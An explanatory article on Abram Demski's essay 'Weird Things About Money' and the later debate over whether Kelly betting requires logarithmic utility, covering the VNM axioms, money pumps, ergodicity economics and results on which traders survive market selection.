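# Abram Demski's "Weird Things About Money" and agents whose utility is not linear in money

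## What the post argues, and the ideas it relies on

*Weird Things About Money* is a short essay by Abram Demski on how money differs from utility, the number decision theorists use to measure how much an agent values an outcome. LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, dates the essay to October 3, 2020 in its *Financial Investing* index. Demski is an AI safety researcher in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. His best-known work, according to MATS's *Abram Demski* profile, is *Embedded Agency*, written with Scott Garrabrant.

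The essay is exploratory. In a comment replying to a reader, Demski describes it as "me reasoning out some of the details for myself", and in a passage on the Great Depression he warns, "I am not really trained in economics".

The post's central question is about coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer will follow strategies that are worse by its own standards. These arguments matter for predicting how capable AI systems will behave. According to LessWrong's wiki page *Utility Functions*, an intelligent system that keeps reducing its exploitable errors should end up acting much as if it had a utility function, even if it stores no such function anywhere. The best-known coherence arguments measure the agent's losses in money and seem to require that it value every dollar equally, which sensible bettors do not do. Demski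 therefore asks why anyone should trust the arguments when they are applied to utility instead of money.

### Expected utility and the VNM axioms

The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the agent's utilities over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If p(o) is the probability of outcome o and u(o) is its utility, then

EU = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Suppose someone assigns a utility of 10 to hearing a concert, 4 to an evening at home and 0 to an evening stuck in traffic. If they have a 60% chance of reaching the concert and will otherwise be stuck in traffic, setting out has an expected utility of 6, so it is better than staying home. If the chance of reaching the concert drops below 40%, staying home is better.

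The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that a theorist can take utilities, such as 10 and 4, as basic and work out what the agent ought to prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities from them. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took the second approach. They laid down four conditions on preferences between gambles, now known as the VNM axioms, which Demski summarizes on the Alignment Forum. Some of the everyday examples below come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory.

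- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who simply cannot compare an apple with an orange, and is not indifferent either, violates this axiom.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. A coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. Those preferences are not transitive.
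- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as having B for certain.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

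Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The continuity axiom implies that such a probability exists.

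This procedure can be applied to money. Suppose an agent is indifferent between owning $200 for certain and flipping a coin to own either $100 or $400. For this agent, $200 lies halfway in utility between $100 and $400, although the halfway point in dollars is $250. The preference is consistent with all four axioms, which do not refer to dollars. An agent can therefore maximize expected utility without maximizing expected money. Much of the confusion about risk comes from treating the two as the same.

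### Linear and logarithmic utility

An agent has linear utility in money if each extra dollar is worth as much to it as the last. Such an agent maximizes expected money and is risk-neutral, so it is indifferent between $50 and a 50% chance of $100. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected payout. In expected utility theory, an agent is risk-averse when its utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and risk-seeking when the function is convex, meaning that each extra dollar adds more.

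Logarithmic utility is the most important concave function here. The agent's utility equals the logarithm of its wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same utility. Going from $100 to $200 adds as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, and halving the agent's wealth subtracts the same amount. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online introduction to the mathematics of betting, credits Bernoulli with the advice to maximize expected log wealth, centuries before gamblers and investors adopted its modern form.

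Consider a fair coin flip on which the agent wins or loses $10. The expected gain in money is zero, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent to it. Someone with logarithmic utility and $100 will end with either $110 or $90, which gives

½ ln 110 + ½ ln 90 = ln √(110 × 90) ≈ ln 99.50

Taking the bet is therefore as good as owning $99.50 for certain, so it costs this person about 50 cents. For someone with $100,000, the same calculation gives a certain sum of $99,999.9995, and the bet costs a twentieth of a cent.

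| Wealth before the bet | Cost of a fair $10 bet, in sure money | Prize needed to justify risking $10 on a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50 cents | $11.11 |
| $1,000 | 5 cents | $10.10 |
| $100,000 | 0.05 cents | $10.001 |

For small bets, the cost is roughly the square of the stake divided by twice the agent's wealth, so the same bet costs an agent who is a thousand times richer a thousandth as much. A log bettor therefore acts almost linearly when the stakes are small relative to wealth, because the logarithmic curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch. The person with $100,000 will accept almost any $10 bet with a positive expected payout, just as a risk-neutral agent would.

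Logarithmic utility no longer resembles linear utility when the stakes are large. For a person with $100 and logarithmic utility, a fair coin flip to win or lose $50 is as bad as a certain loss of about $13.40. The same person would refuse a flip that risks the whole $100 at any odds, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

### Dutch books and money pumps

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee it a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* supplement gives an example. An agent believes to degree 0.51 that a statement is true, and also to degree 0.51 that it is false. It will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. If a bookmaker sells it both bets, the agent pays $1.02 and gets back exactly $1, losing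 2 cents whether the statement is true or false.

The Dutch book argument is meant to show a fault in the agent's degrees of belief, which add up to more than one. But the step from a belief of 0.51 to a price of 51 cents also relies on an assumption about money. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) explicitly assumes that the bettor is risk-neutral and has utility linear in some quantity, and uses money to represent that quantity for convenience.

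A money pump exploits an agent's preferences through a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example in which a dean in 1955 has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate holds the first. When two posts are one rank apart, the candidate prefers the higher rank because the difference in pay is small, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more.

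These preferences are circular. The candidate pays the dean $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, $20 more to move up to the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

Gustafsson defends the axioms of expected utility theory with arguments of this type, in versions that also work against agents who know in advance which trades they will be offered.

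### The order of the argument

Demski's first section is titled "Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be logarithmic".

1. Risk aversion is permissible. People sometimes talk as though it were irrational in itself, because an expected-utility maximizer looks only at averages and attaches no penalty to variance. But the averages are averages of utility, and utility may be concave in money. People do seem to behave as if it were, and the pleasure that one person gets from a dollar plainly shrinks as that person grows richer. Demski adds a qualification: somebody who cares about others can go on buying a great deal of pleasure by giving money to those who have less, so from an altruistic standpoint the value of money falls off much more slowly.

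2. Risk-neutral agents can nevertheless profit from risk-averse ones by selling them insurance. Suppose the log bettor with $100 is stuck with the $10 coin flip. This person would pay up to 50 cents to be rid of it. A risk-neutral insurer, for whom taking over the flip costs nothing on average, can charge 30 cents and make 30 cents in expectation. The customer is content, having paid less than the risk was worth to them. Over many such contracts, however, money flows on average from the risk-averse to the risk-neutral. Risk-seeking agents lose out as well, since others can charge them an entrance fee for gambles. One might conclude that risk-neutral agents will accumulate the money, and that a market will therefore evolve towards linear utility.

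3. Demski rejects that conclusion because of Kelly betting, a method named after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of their wealth that maximizes its long-run growth rate, which is also the fraction that maximizes expected log wealth. Demski appeals to a theorem that Kelly bettors come to dominate a diverse market, even though bettors who maximize expected money still have the most money on average. The insurance trade survives in this picture, but with Kelly bettors on both sides. Taking over the $10 flip costs a log bettor with $100,000 a twentieth of a cent, while the one with $100 will pay up to 50 cents to escape it, so any price in between suits them both. Rich Kelly bettors behave almost like expected-money maximizers and sell insurance to poorer ones. To that limited extent, Demski thinks, the idea of a market approaching linearity was right.

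4. Money-pump arguments therefore leave room for logarithmic value. Demski observes that Dutch-book arguments take it for granted that an agent will accept any bet whose expected value is not negative, whereas money-pump arguments can derive this willingness from other assumptions. In both, "money" acts very much like utility. Demski also refers to Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong author, who had summarized the case for applying the VNM axioms directly to real money, which would make agents risk-neutral. On Demski's reading these arguments come close to forcing an agent to maximize expected money, but do not quite succeed, and the Kelly bettor fits into the gap.

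5. Why, then, trust the arguments about utility? Kelly betting does not conflict with expected utility maximization, since an agent can maximize the expectation of the logarithm of its money. But somebody who came to believe in expected utility because of money pumps has a problem. If the arguments fail for the very thing they are stated in, Demski asks, "why would they apply to utility any better?"

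Demski suggests that utility is by definition the quantity for which the arguments work. A Kelly bettor's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, so the bettor's money can be rescaled into a utility whose expected value the bettor maximizes. In the second half of the post, which is about debt, Demski claims that money "wants to go negative, but can't", because people treat negative balances as real for many purposes, but nobody can guarantee that a debtor will pay.

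## Kelly betting and whether it requires logarithmic utility

*Weird Things About Money* illustrates Kelly betting with an investment that triples the money put into it half the time and loses all of it the other half. Each dollar invested returns $1.50 on average, so an agent that maximizes expected money will invest everything it has. A Kelly bettor invests only part of its bankroll, the money it has available to bet.

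### The Kelly fraction for this bet

Let f be the fraction of wealth that the bettor stakes. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + 2f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds the bettor wins about half the time, so its average gain in log wealth per round approaches

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f)

The same expression gives the expected gain in log wealth from a single round. That is why the fraction that maximizes long-run growth also maximizes expected log wealth. At the maximum, the slope of g is zero:

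1/(1 + 2f) − 1/(2(1 − f)) = 0

The solution is f = ¼. If a bettor stakes a quarter of its wealth, each win multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and each loss multiplies it by 0.75, so one win and one loss together leave the bettor 12.5% richer. *The Kelly Criterion* applies the same method to an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. The Kelly bettor stakes 20% of its wealth, and its wealth grows by about 2% per round.

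Over 100 rounds of Demski's bet, the size of the stake makes an enormous difference.

| Share staked each round | Wealth after 50 wins and 50 losses | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter (Kelly) | about 360 times the start | about 130,000 times the start |
| A half | the same as the start | about 4.9 billion times the start |
| Everything | nothing | about 4 × 10¹⁷ times the start |

The all-in bettor's expected wealth is 1.5¹⁰⁰ times its starting wealth, but it has money left only if it wins all 100 rounds, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. The Kelly bettor's typical result is 1.125⁵⁰ times its starting wealth, and it finishes ahead if it wins at least 42 rounds, which happens about 96% of the time.

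### Many rounds or many bettors

A commenter on the essay objected that Demski had mistaken where the logarithm in Kelly's formula comes from. The commenter argued that it appears because winnings compound and has nothing to do with how much a bettor enjoys an extra dollar, so anyone who expects to make many more bets should use the formula, whatever they eventually want the money for. Kelly's 1956 paper gives a similar reason, which is that the logarithms of successive returns add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them.

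The commenter also denied that Kelly betting is compatible with maximizing expectations, since the Kelly bettor deliberately accepts a lower average. In the commenter's account, the conflict is over whether the number of bettors or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. Suppose a million people bet everything on Demski's investment for 10 rounds. About 977 of them will still have money, each with 59,049 times the starting sum. The average across all million is about 58 times the start, compared with about 3.2 for a million Kelly bettors. If the same million people continue to 100 rounds, almost certainly every all-in bettor is broke, while the typical Kelly bettor has 360 times the start. But with a group much larger than 2¹⁰⁰, the all-in bettors would again have the higher average. For a group of any fixed size, Kelly betting comes out ahead if the game is long enough, though at any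 fixed length a large enough group would put all-in betting ahead.

Demski accepted this description of the conflict and agreed that he had constructed a utility function to fit the Kelly bettor's behaviour. He defended this with the essay's point that the behaviour satisfies the VNM axioms. He also hoped that someone could combine the two approaches into a more robust theory than either.

The commenter also worried that an agent with logarithmic utility bets the same way with one round left as with a thousand, although the case for Kelly betting depended on having many rounds. The commenter's second worry was that someone could offer bets that compound in utility instead of money. The argument from compounding would then support Kelly betting in utility, so the utility function an observer inferred from the bettor's choices would depend on the bets offered. Demski agreed with the second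 point. His defence therefore shows that a Kelly bettor can be an expected-utility maximizer, but it does not explain why an agent would have logarithmic preferences.

A later reply to Demski turned the order of the limits into a formal rule for agents with linear utility. The rule compares two strategies, each followed by a group of n bettors, as the number of rounds goes to infinity and then n does. Strategy A ranks at least as high as strategy B if the probability that A's group has at least as much total money as B's stays above zero. For games with a fixed number of rounds, the rule agrees with expected utility maximization. For an endless series of triple-or-lose bets, it selects Kelly betting, but taking the limits in the opposite order selects betting everything. An agent with linear utility can therefore have a reason to bet Kelly, but only if the game has no last round and the agent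 accepts this order of limits.

### SimonM's post and Demski's reply

SimonM's LessWrong post *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* makes the case for compounding at greater length. One of its examples is a stock that either rises 50% or falls 40% each day, with equal probability. Its average daily return is 5%, but a rise and a fall together turn $100 into $90, so someone who keeps all their wealth in the stock will almost certainly lose money over time. Someone who keeps only a tenth of their wealth in it turns $100 into $100.80 over the same two days. SimonM grants that Kelly betting maximizes expected log wealth, but thinks repetition is the more useful way to understand it, because people know they want to act in ways they can repeat without risking ruin, even though they do not know their utility functions.

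Demski replied on March 1, 2021, that almost every sound argument for the Kelly formula must at some point imply that the agent's utility is logarithmic in money. He went through the usual arguments to show where each one implies this or fails.

Repetition alone does not change what an agent with linear utility should do. If the returns R₁ and R₂ on two bets are independent, then

E[R₁ × R₂] = E[R₁] × E[R₂]

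so the agent maximizes its expected final wealth by maximizing the expected return on each bet separately. Given a 51% chance to double its money and a 49% chance to lose it, such an agent bets everything, every time. Demski thinks that people who find this crazy have learned something about their preferences: they do not value money linearly, even for a single bet.

This result surprises people who know the subject. In the written dialogue *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, Baker was at first convinced that a bettor with linear utility would stake less in the early rounds of a long game, to protect money for later rounds. The participants then worked backwards from the last round. The bettor stakes everything in that round, so its expected final wealth is a fixed multiple of the money it brings into it. In the round before, it therefore maximizes its expected money by staking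 everything again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and Baker conceded the point.

Many derivations of Kelly's formula optimize for the typical outcome, such as 50 wins in 100 rounds. Demski objects that small departures from that outcome matter a lot. Someone who starts with $100 and stakes half their wealth each round ends with $100 after 50 wins, $400 after 51 and $25 after 49. The $400 and $25 results are each almost as likely as the $100 result, and they average $212.50.

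John Wentworth, another LessWrong author, had pointed out that over many rounds the Kelly rule also maximizes median wealth, or wealth at any other fixed percentile. Demski thinks these are poor goals in general. An agent that maximizes its median outcome does not care how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. One that maximizes its 2nd-percentile outcome has no reason to prefer one option to another if it faces an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. A strategy that was best at every percentile would suit any agent that prefers more money to less, but no such strategy exists for a fixed number of rounds, because the all-in bettor always has the most money if every bet wins.

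### Averages over time

Ole Peters, the main developer of ergodicity economics, rejects averaging over possible outcomes because an individual lives through only one sequence of events and cannot share money with the versions of themselves who had better luck. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Gell-Mann instead evaluate gambles by how fast wealth grows over time. They look for an "ergodic observable", a quantity whose expected value stays constant and whose long-run time average converges to that value with probability one.

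Which quantity is ergodic depends on how gambles affect wealth. If each round adds or subtracts an amount independent of the bettor's wealth, the change in wealth is ergodic, and the best choice is the one an agent with linear utility would make. If each round multiplies wealth, the change in log wealth is ergodic, and the best choice is the Kelly bet. Peters and Gell-Mann use the logarithm to describe how money grows, not anyone's psychology, so they conclude that "no utility function is needed".

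Demski welcomes ergodicity economics as a true alternative to standard decision theory, but he does not think it justifies Kelly betting. Wealth has no stable long-run average, so Peters has to choose another quantity to average. He chooses the growth rate, which compares wealth between rounds as a ratio rather than a difference, and Demski argues that this is a disguised way of taking the logarithm. The method also requires the agent to treat its present decision as part of an endless series, although real lives end and a single decision could belong to many different series.

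Peters and Gell-Mann answer the charge that the logarithm is an arbitrary choice, at least where wealth multiplies. They regard the isolated gamble as the artificial case, because someone who loses their house cannot bet it again, and they hold that the way wealth changes determines which growth rate to use. They accept that their methods are not meant for a coin toss after which the player dies. Their answer does not explain why an agent should care more about its growth rate than about its average final wealth, which is the point on which Demski and Peters disagree.

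### Whether many future bets lead to logarithmic utility

Before writing his reply, Demski thought there was a better argument from repetition. The value of money in hand depends on the bets still to come. Suppose someone needs $5 for the bus and has no other use for money. If they have only $2.50, it is worthless to them. But if a stranger offers a fair double-or-nothing bet, the $2.50 gives them a half chance of riding. Economists call the value of money in view of future opportunities its derived utility, and compute it backwards from the final date, as in *Investing for the Short and the Long Term*. Demski expected that after enough bets, the derived utility of almost any risk-averse agent would resemble a logarithm.

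SimonM's post drew his attention to a result that the economist Jan Mossin published in 1968. Mossin showed that some agents, which economists call myopic, can choose each bet as if it were their last and still do as well as possible over the whole series. If returns are independent from round to round and the agent can stake any share of its wealth, the utility functions with this property are the logarithm and the power functions, which include linear utility.

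Square-root utility shows why this was a problem for Demski. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so for an agent with wealth W,

E[√(W × R₁ × R₂)] = √W × E[√R₁] × E[√R₂]

The agent does best by maximizing the expected square root of each return separately. On the triple-or-lose bet, it maximizes

½√(1 + 2f) + ½√(1 − f)

and the answer is f = ½. It stakes half its wealth in every round, whether one round remains or a million. A win then doubles its wealth and a loss halves it, so its typical growth is zero. The agent is risk-averse and it maximizes expected utility, yet no number of future bets moves it towards the Kelly fraction. By its own standard it is right not to move: over 100 rounds its strategy multiplies the expected square root of its wealth by about 361, while Kelly betting would multiply it by only about 85.

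The logarithm has one advantage over the other functions. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* proves that when returns are correlated from one round to the next, only an agent with logarithmic utility can ignore later rounds without loss.

Demski was right that many future bets can change an agent's behaviour, but wrong about where they lead in general. Long horizons push different investors towards similar strategies, but usually not towards Kelly betting. According to *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (2011), the best portfolio for an investor with a distant horizon approaches the best portfolio for some power or logarithmic utility. Which one depends on how the investor values money at very high levels of wealth. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model* (2014) gives the intuition. When interest rates are positive, securing any fixed sum in the distant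 future costs almost nothing today, so an investor's early choices depend on the value of wealth beyond that sum. Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, finds that convergence is faster when the investor's utility quickly approaches a power function as wealth rises.

### Beating other bettors

Demski accepted one argument for Kelly betting that does not rely on logarithmic utility. SimonM had listed as one of Kelly's advantages that no other strategy beats it more than half the time. People like to be richer than those around them, so this could matter to them whatever the shape of their utility function.

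The claim is too strong. On a single even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, someone who stakes slightly more than the Kelly bettor has a 60% chance of finishing ahead. SimonM also lists a more reliable property, which is that the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is never more than one. No rival therefore has more than an even chance of finishing with twice the Kelly bettor's money. On the triple-or-lose bet, the expected ratio is exactly one for every strategy. After 100 rounds, the all-in bettor has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being 2¹⁰⁰ times as rich as the Kelly bettor, and otherwise has nothing. Demski now thought that this advantage "sometimes" lets Kelly bettors take over a market.

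By the end of the reply, Demski no longer believed that agents with varied goals will converge on Kelly betting, and he thought the typical-outcome arguments were much weaker than he had supposed. He still believed, on other evidence, that human utility is roughly logarithmic in money, which makes Kelly betting a decent rule of thumb for people. In 2020 he had called logarithmic utility "the correct view" for bettors in a market, but the reply supports only a claim about human preferences, which other kinds of agent may not share. The reply does not affect his earlier point that a Kelly bettor's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms.

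### Bounded utility

Later defenders of Kelly betting tried to recover part of what Demski had given up. *Why bet Kelly?* starts from the fact that, after many rounds, the strategy with the highest expected log return is almost certain to leave the bettor richer than any given alternative. An alternative can have higher expected utility only if events of negligible probability dominate the calculation, as they do for the all-in bettor with linear utility. They cannot dominate if the agent's utility is bounded above and below and extra money still matters to the agent at the wealth it is likely to reach.

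The argument applies only when the bettor's own wealth limits its stakes. If other people will accept only small bets and the bettor never runs short of funds, its winnings add up instead of compounding. The same essay concludes that the bettor should then maximize expected money in each round. Wentworth makes a similar point about high-frequency traders, who often could not bet twice as much even with twice the money.

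Another essay called *Why Bet Kelly?* uses backward induction to analyse a donor whose money saves lives in proportion to its amount, up to a limit beyond which more money saves no more lives. If the donor first has a long series of favourable bets to make, the derived utility of their current wealth looks surprisingly like a logarithm, and falls steeply as wealth approaches zero.

The triple-or-lose bet shows how this curve arises. Suppose that only the donor's first $900 is useful.

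- With no bets left, each dollar up to $900 is worth one useful dollar.
- With one bet left, a donor with less than $300 should stake everything, and each extra dollar is worth $1.50. A donor with more than $300 should stake just enough to reach $900 with a win, and each extra dollar is worth 75 cents.
- With two bets left, an extra dollar is worth $2.25 to a donor with less than $100, about $1.13 between $100 and $500, and about 56 cents between $500 and $900.

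Each further bet adds another bend, so the value of an extra dollar falls in more and more steps as wealth rises, roughly as it does for an agent with logarithmic utility. However, *Why Bet Kelly?* warns that the best bet may be significantly larger or smaller than the Kelly bet.

How close Kelly betting is to the optimal strategy depends on the bettor's starting wealth. It is close if the bettor starts so poor that, even after many rounds, its likely wealth is in the range where extra money still matters. If the bettor starts with a fixed sum and the number of rounds keeps growing, it will probably become so rich that extra money hardly matters, and avoiding a run of bad luck matters more. For example, if an agent's utility is −1/W, one of Mossin's power functions, its utility stays below zero however rich it becomes. On the triple-or-lose bet, this agent stakes about 12% of its wealth in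 every round, roughly half the Kelly fraction.

The mathematics is largely settled, since the utility function, the bets and the number of rounds together determine how much to stake. People still disagree about whether an agent may ignore extreme outcomes of negligible probability when its utility function gives them great weight. *Why bet Kelly?* treats ignoring them as common sense, on the grounds that nobody hands money to a stranger who promises a tiny chance of an astronomical reward. Demski is drawn to the same idea because it would explain what seems wrong with the all-in bettor, but he regards it as a hack and knows of no sound general principle behind it. *local memes against geometric rationality* avoids the issue by defending Kelly betting on grounds of fairness, and concedes that long-run arguments are weak when only a few rounds remain.

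## Limited funds, debt and which bettors a market favours

The second half of *Weird Things About Money* is about debt. Demski compares debt to a hack in a computer program, because a debtor may go bankrupt, die or disappear without paying. One commenter replied that debt is no more of a hack than money, since both are claims on an uncertain future, and that zero is not a special number. But zero is special for a gambler who cannot borrow, because a gambler with no money and no credit has to stop betting.

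### What a limited bankroll changes

Dutch-book and money-pump arguments tend to assume an unlimited bankroll. Demski points out that without one, the agent may not have enough money for the next trade. An agent that believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51 is certain to lose 2 cents only if it has $1.02 to buy both tickets. With 60 cents it can buy just one, which is an ordinary gamble. The job candidate of 1955, with $30 to spend, pays $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant post, then cannot afford the next swap and is left with a contract they prefer to the first.

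Limited funds are a weaker defence than they seem, because the bookmaker can sell tickets that pay 10 cents instead of $1, and the dean can charge $1 a swap. A small bankroll limits the agent's losses but does not correct the beliefs or preferences that cause them.

Kelly betting needs a finite bankroll from the start, because the bettor stakes a fraction of it. The logarithm is undefined for zero or negative sums, and Demski thinks the method might have to be adjusted or abandoned for an agent in debt. An agent that maximizes expected money and has unlimited credit has no limit on the stake it would accept for a favourable bet.

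Suppose a gambler stakes $100 in every round on the bet that triples the stake or loses it. The average gain is $50 a round. With unlimited credit the gambler can sit out any run of losses, and will almost certainly be far ahead in the end. With $100 and no credit, the first loss may be the last. If q is the chance of eventual ruin, then

q = ½ + ½q³

because half the time the gambler loses at once, and otherwise has three stakes of $100 and is ruined only by losing all three. The answer is about 62%. A gambler who starts with $1,000 has less than a 1% chance of ruin on the same bets. Ruin is also what removes bad bettors from a market. If everyone could borrow without limit, nobody would ever have to leave, however badly they bet.

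Demski sees a problem with making credit too easy. If people could go on borrowing, spending would not reduce what they could buy later, and "everyone should just spend like crazy". Theories that equate money with utility avoid this problem because their agents value money for itself and not for what it buys. Too little money is also bad. Demski gives the example of the Great Depression, when people needed work and work needed doing but nobody had the money to pay for it. A commenter added a step missing from this explanation, which is that the shortage of money made customary wages too high, and workers would not accept fewer dollars, or were not allowed to, even when those dollars bought more than before.

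### Whether the bettors share their luck

Demski's 2020 argument for logarithmic value relies heavily on the claim that Kelly bettors come to dominate a diverse market. Demski writes that "it is a theorem" but cites no source. One reader asked for a reference, and another, who had not seen the theorem either, offered a counterexample.

In this example, every bettor starts with $1 and has a 75% chance, in each round, of doubling whatever they stake. The Kelly bettor stakes half their wealth, so a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.25 per round for the Kelly bettor and 1.5 for the all-in bettor. If each of a million all-in bettors has independent luck, about 56,000 will still have money after 10 rounds, with $1,024 each. Together they hold about $58 million, against about $9 million for a million Kelly bettors. As with the triple-or-lose bet,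 a large enough group of all-in bettors can hold more money in total than an equal number of Kelly bettors.

The commenter who replied disputed the assumption that the bettors' luck is independent, not the arithmetic. Bettors in one market usually bet on the same events, such as a horse race or the movement of a share price. One loss then bankrupts every all-in bettor at once, and the chance that they last 10 rounds is about 6%, however many of them there are. If their luck were independent, they could trade shares in one another's bets until each held a small part of every bet. A million pooled bets return very nearly 1.5 times the stake every round. With so little risk left, a Kelly bettor would stake everything, just as the all-in bettors do.

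The first commenter accepted this and kept a narrower claim, that Kelly bettors control most of the wealth in almost every market where people can trade risks. In these markets, the all-in bettors buy up risks until they are almost certainly ruined. The all-in bettors still have more total wealth across all possible markets, because of the few in which they never lose.

Economists have had a very similar argument about "noise traders", who invest on mistaken beliefs. J. Bradford DeLong and three colleagues argued in 1991 that such traders could thrive as a group even if each one was likely to fail, since a lucky few would grow rich enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, answer with a model in which every trader bets on a separate coin. The noise traders end up with all the wealth if the number of traders goes to infinity before the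 number of rounds does, and with none if the order is reversed. Blume and Easley call only the second order correct, because "infinities do not exist in real economies".

That reason also counts against assuming infinite time. But the 75% bet shows why the number of rounds usually matters more in practice than the number of bettors. To keep even one expected survivor among those who bet everything each round, the number of bettors has to grow exponentially with the number of rounds. If a million people bet this way, the expected number of survivors falls below one after about 48 rounds. With a billion, it takes only about 24 rounds more.

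### What economists have proved about market selection

In 1992, Blume and Easley published the result closest to Demski's theorem. According to Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), they showed that when everyone saves by the same rule, the agents who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth one period later end up with all the wealth. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) gives the conditions. The winner must save at least as large a share of its wealth as anyone else and must know the true probabilities. It divides its savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to those probabilities.

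For an event with a 60% chance, at even odds, this means putting 60% of the money on the event and 40% against it. The two bets partly cancel, leaving the Kelly bettor's net stake of 20%. As long as the odds stay even, such a trader's wealth grows by about 2% a round. A trader with logarithmic utility who wrongly puts the chance at 65% grows by about 1.5%. A trader with square-root utility and correct beliefs puts 69% on the event and 31% against, and grows by only about 0.1%. The mistaken trader overtakes the well-informed one, and by 1992 Blume and Easley had shown that this can happen in markets too. If nobody follows the logarithmic rule, the traders who predict best may not be the ones who win.

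In a related result from 1999, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends will almost surely fail in finite time. As Blume and Easley explain, such a firm pays out so much that its reserves never rise above a certain level, so a long enough string of losses will bankrupt it. Firms that keep more in reserve can survive indefinitely.

So far this favours Demski, but the outcome changes when traders choose how much to save. Sandroni found that among such traders, if they discount the future at the same rate, those who make accurate predictions prosper most. In 2006 Blume and Easley extended this result to a broad class of economies with complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome. Attitudes to risk do not affect who survives in these economies.

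The reason lies in how two traders, A and B, divide what there is to consume. Let c be a trader's consumption, u′(c) the value of a little more of it, and β the trader's discount factor, which is higher for more patient people. Let P be the probability the trader had given to the events that have actually happened. When all worthwhile trades have taken place, after t periods,

u′(c) for A ÷ u′(c) for B = k × (βB/βA)^t × (PB/PA)

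where k is a constant. If A and B are equally patient and have the same beliefs, the right-hand side never changes, so neither can squeeze the other out, whatever the shape of their utility functions. If B's beliefs are more accurate, PB/PA grows without limit. B cannot consume more than the whole economy produces, so the value of extra consumption to B cannot fall to nothing. It must therefore rise without limit for A, which happens only if A's consumption shrinks to zero.

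When the same random process repeats each period, Blume and Easley reduce a trader's prospects to one number, the survival index:

s = ln β − Σ p × ln(p/b)

Here p is the true probability of an outcome, b is the trader's belief, and the sum measures how far the beliefs are from the truth. Traders whose index is below the highest disappear from the market. A more patient trader can therefore outlast one with more accurate beliefs. Suppose the event with a 60% chance recurs. One trader believes the chance is 60% and has a discount factor of 0.95, while another believes it is 65% and has a discount factor of 0.96. Their indices are about −0.051 and −0.046, so the second trader takes over, and the price of a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens settles at 65 cents.

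These results do not show that a linear bettor would do as well as a Kelly bettor. Blume and Easley assume that utility is strictly concave and that the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so no trader in their theorem would accept a chance of having nothing. Logarithmic and square-root utility meet these conditions, but linear utility does not, so the theorem does not cover bettors who maximize expected money. It does rule out the stronger claim that only logarithmic utility survives selection, because a square-root trader with correct beliefs can last as long as a logarithmic one.

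The theorem also assumes that total resources neither grow without bound nor shrink to zero. In an economy that grows by 2% a period, a square-root trader's index rises by about 0.01 compared with a logarithmic trader's. If the two are equally patient, the square-root trader can therefore believe 65% instead of 60% and still win. This advantage comes from the square-root trader's greater willingness to postpone consumption in a growing economy. Blume and Easley do not attribute it to risk tolerance, because it would exist even without uncertainty.

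Incomplete markets can reverse the result. Blume and Easley construct a case in which one trader correctly expects an asset to double their money and another wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because of this mistake, and the first trader has no asset with which to bet against it. They begin with equal wealth, but after ten periods the trader with correct beliefs has less than 2% of their combined wealth. Blume and Easley also report a remark of Sandroni's that, even when markets are incomplete, they favour traders with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility, which is the utility Kelly bettors maximise.

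### Trying to be richer than a rival

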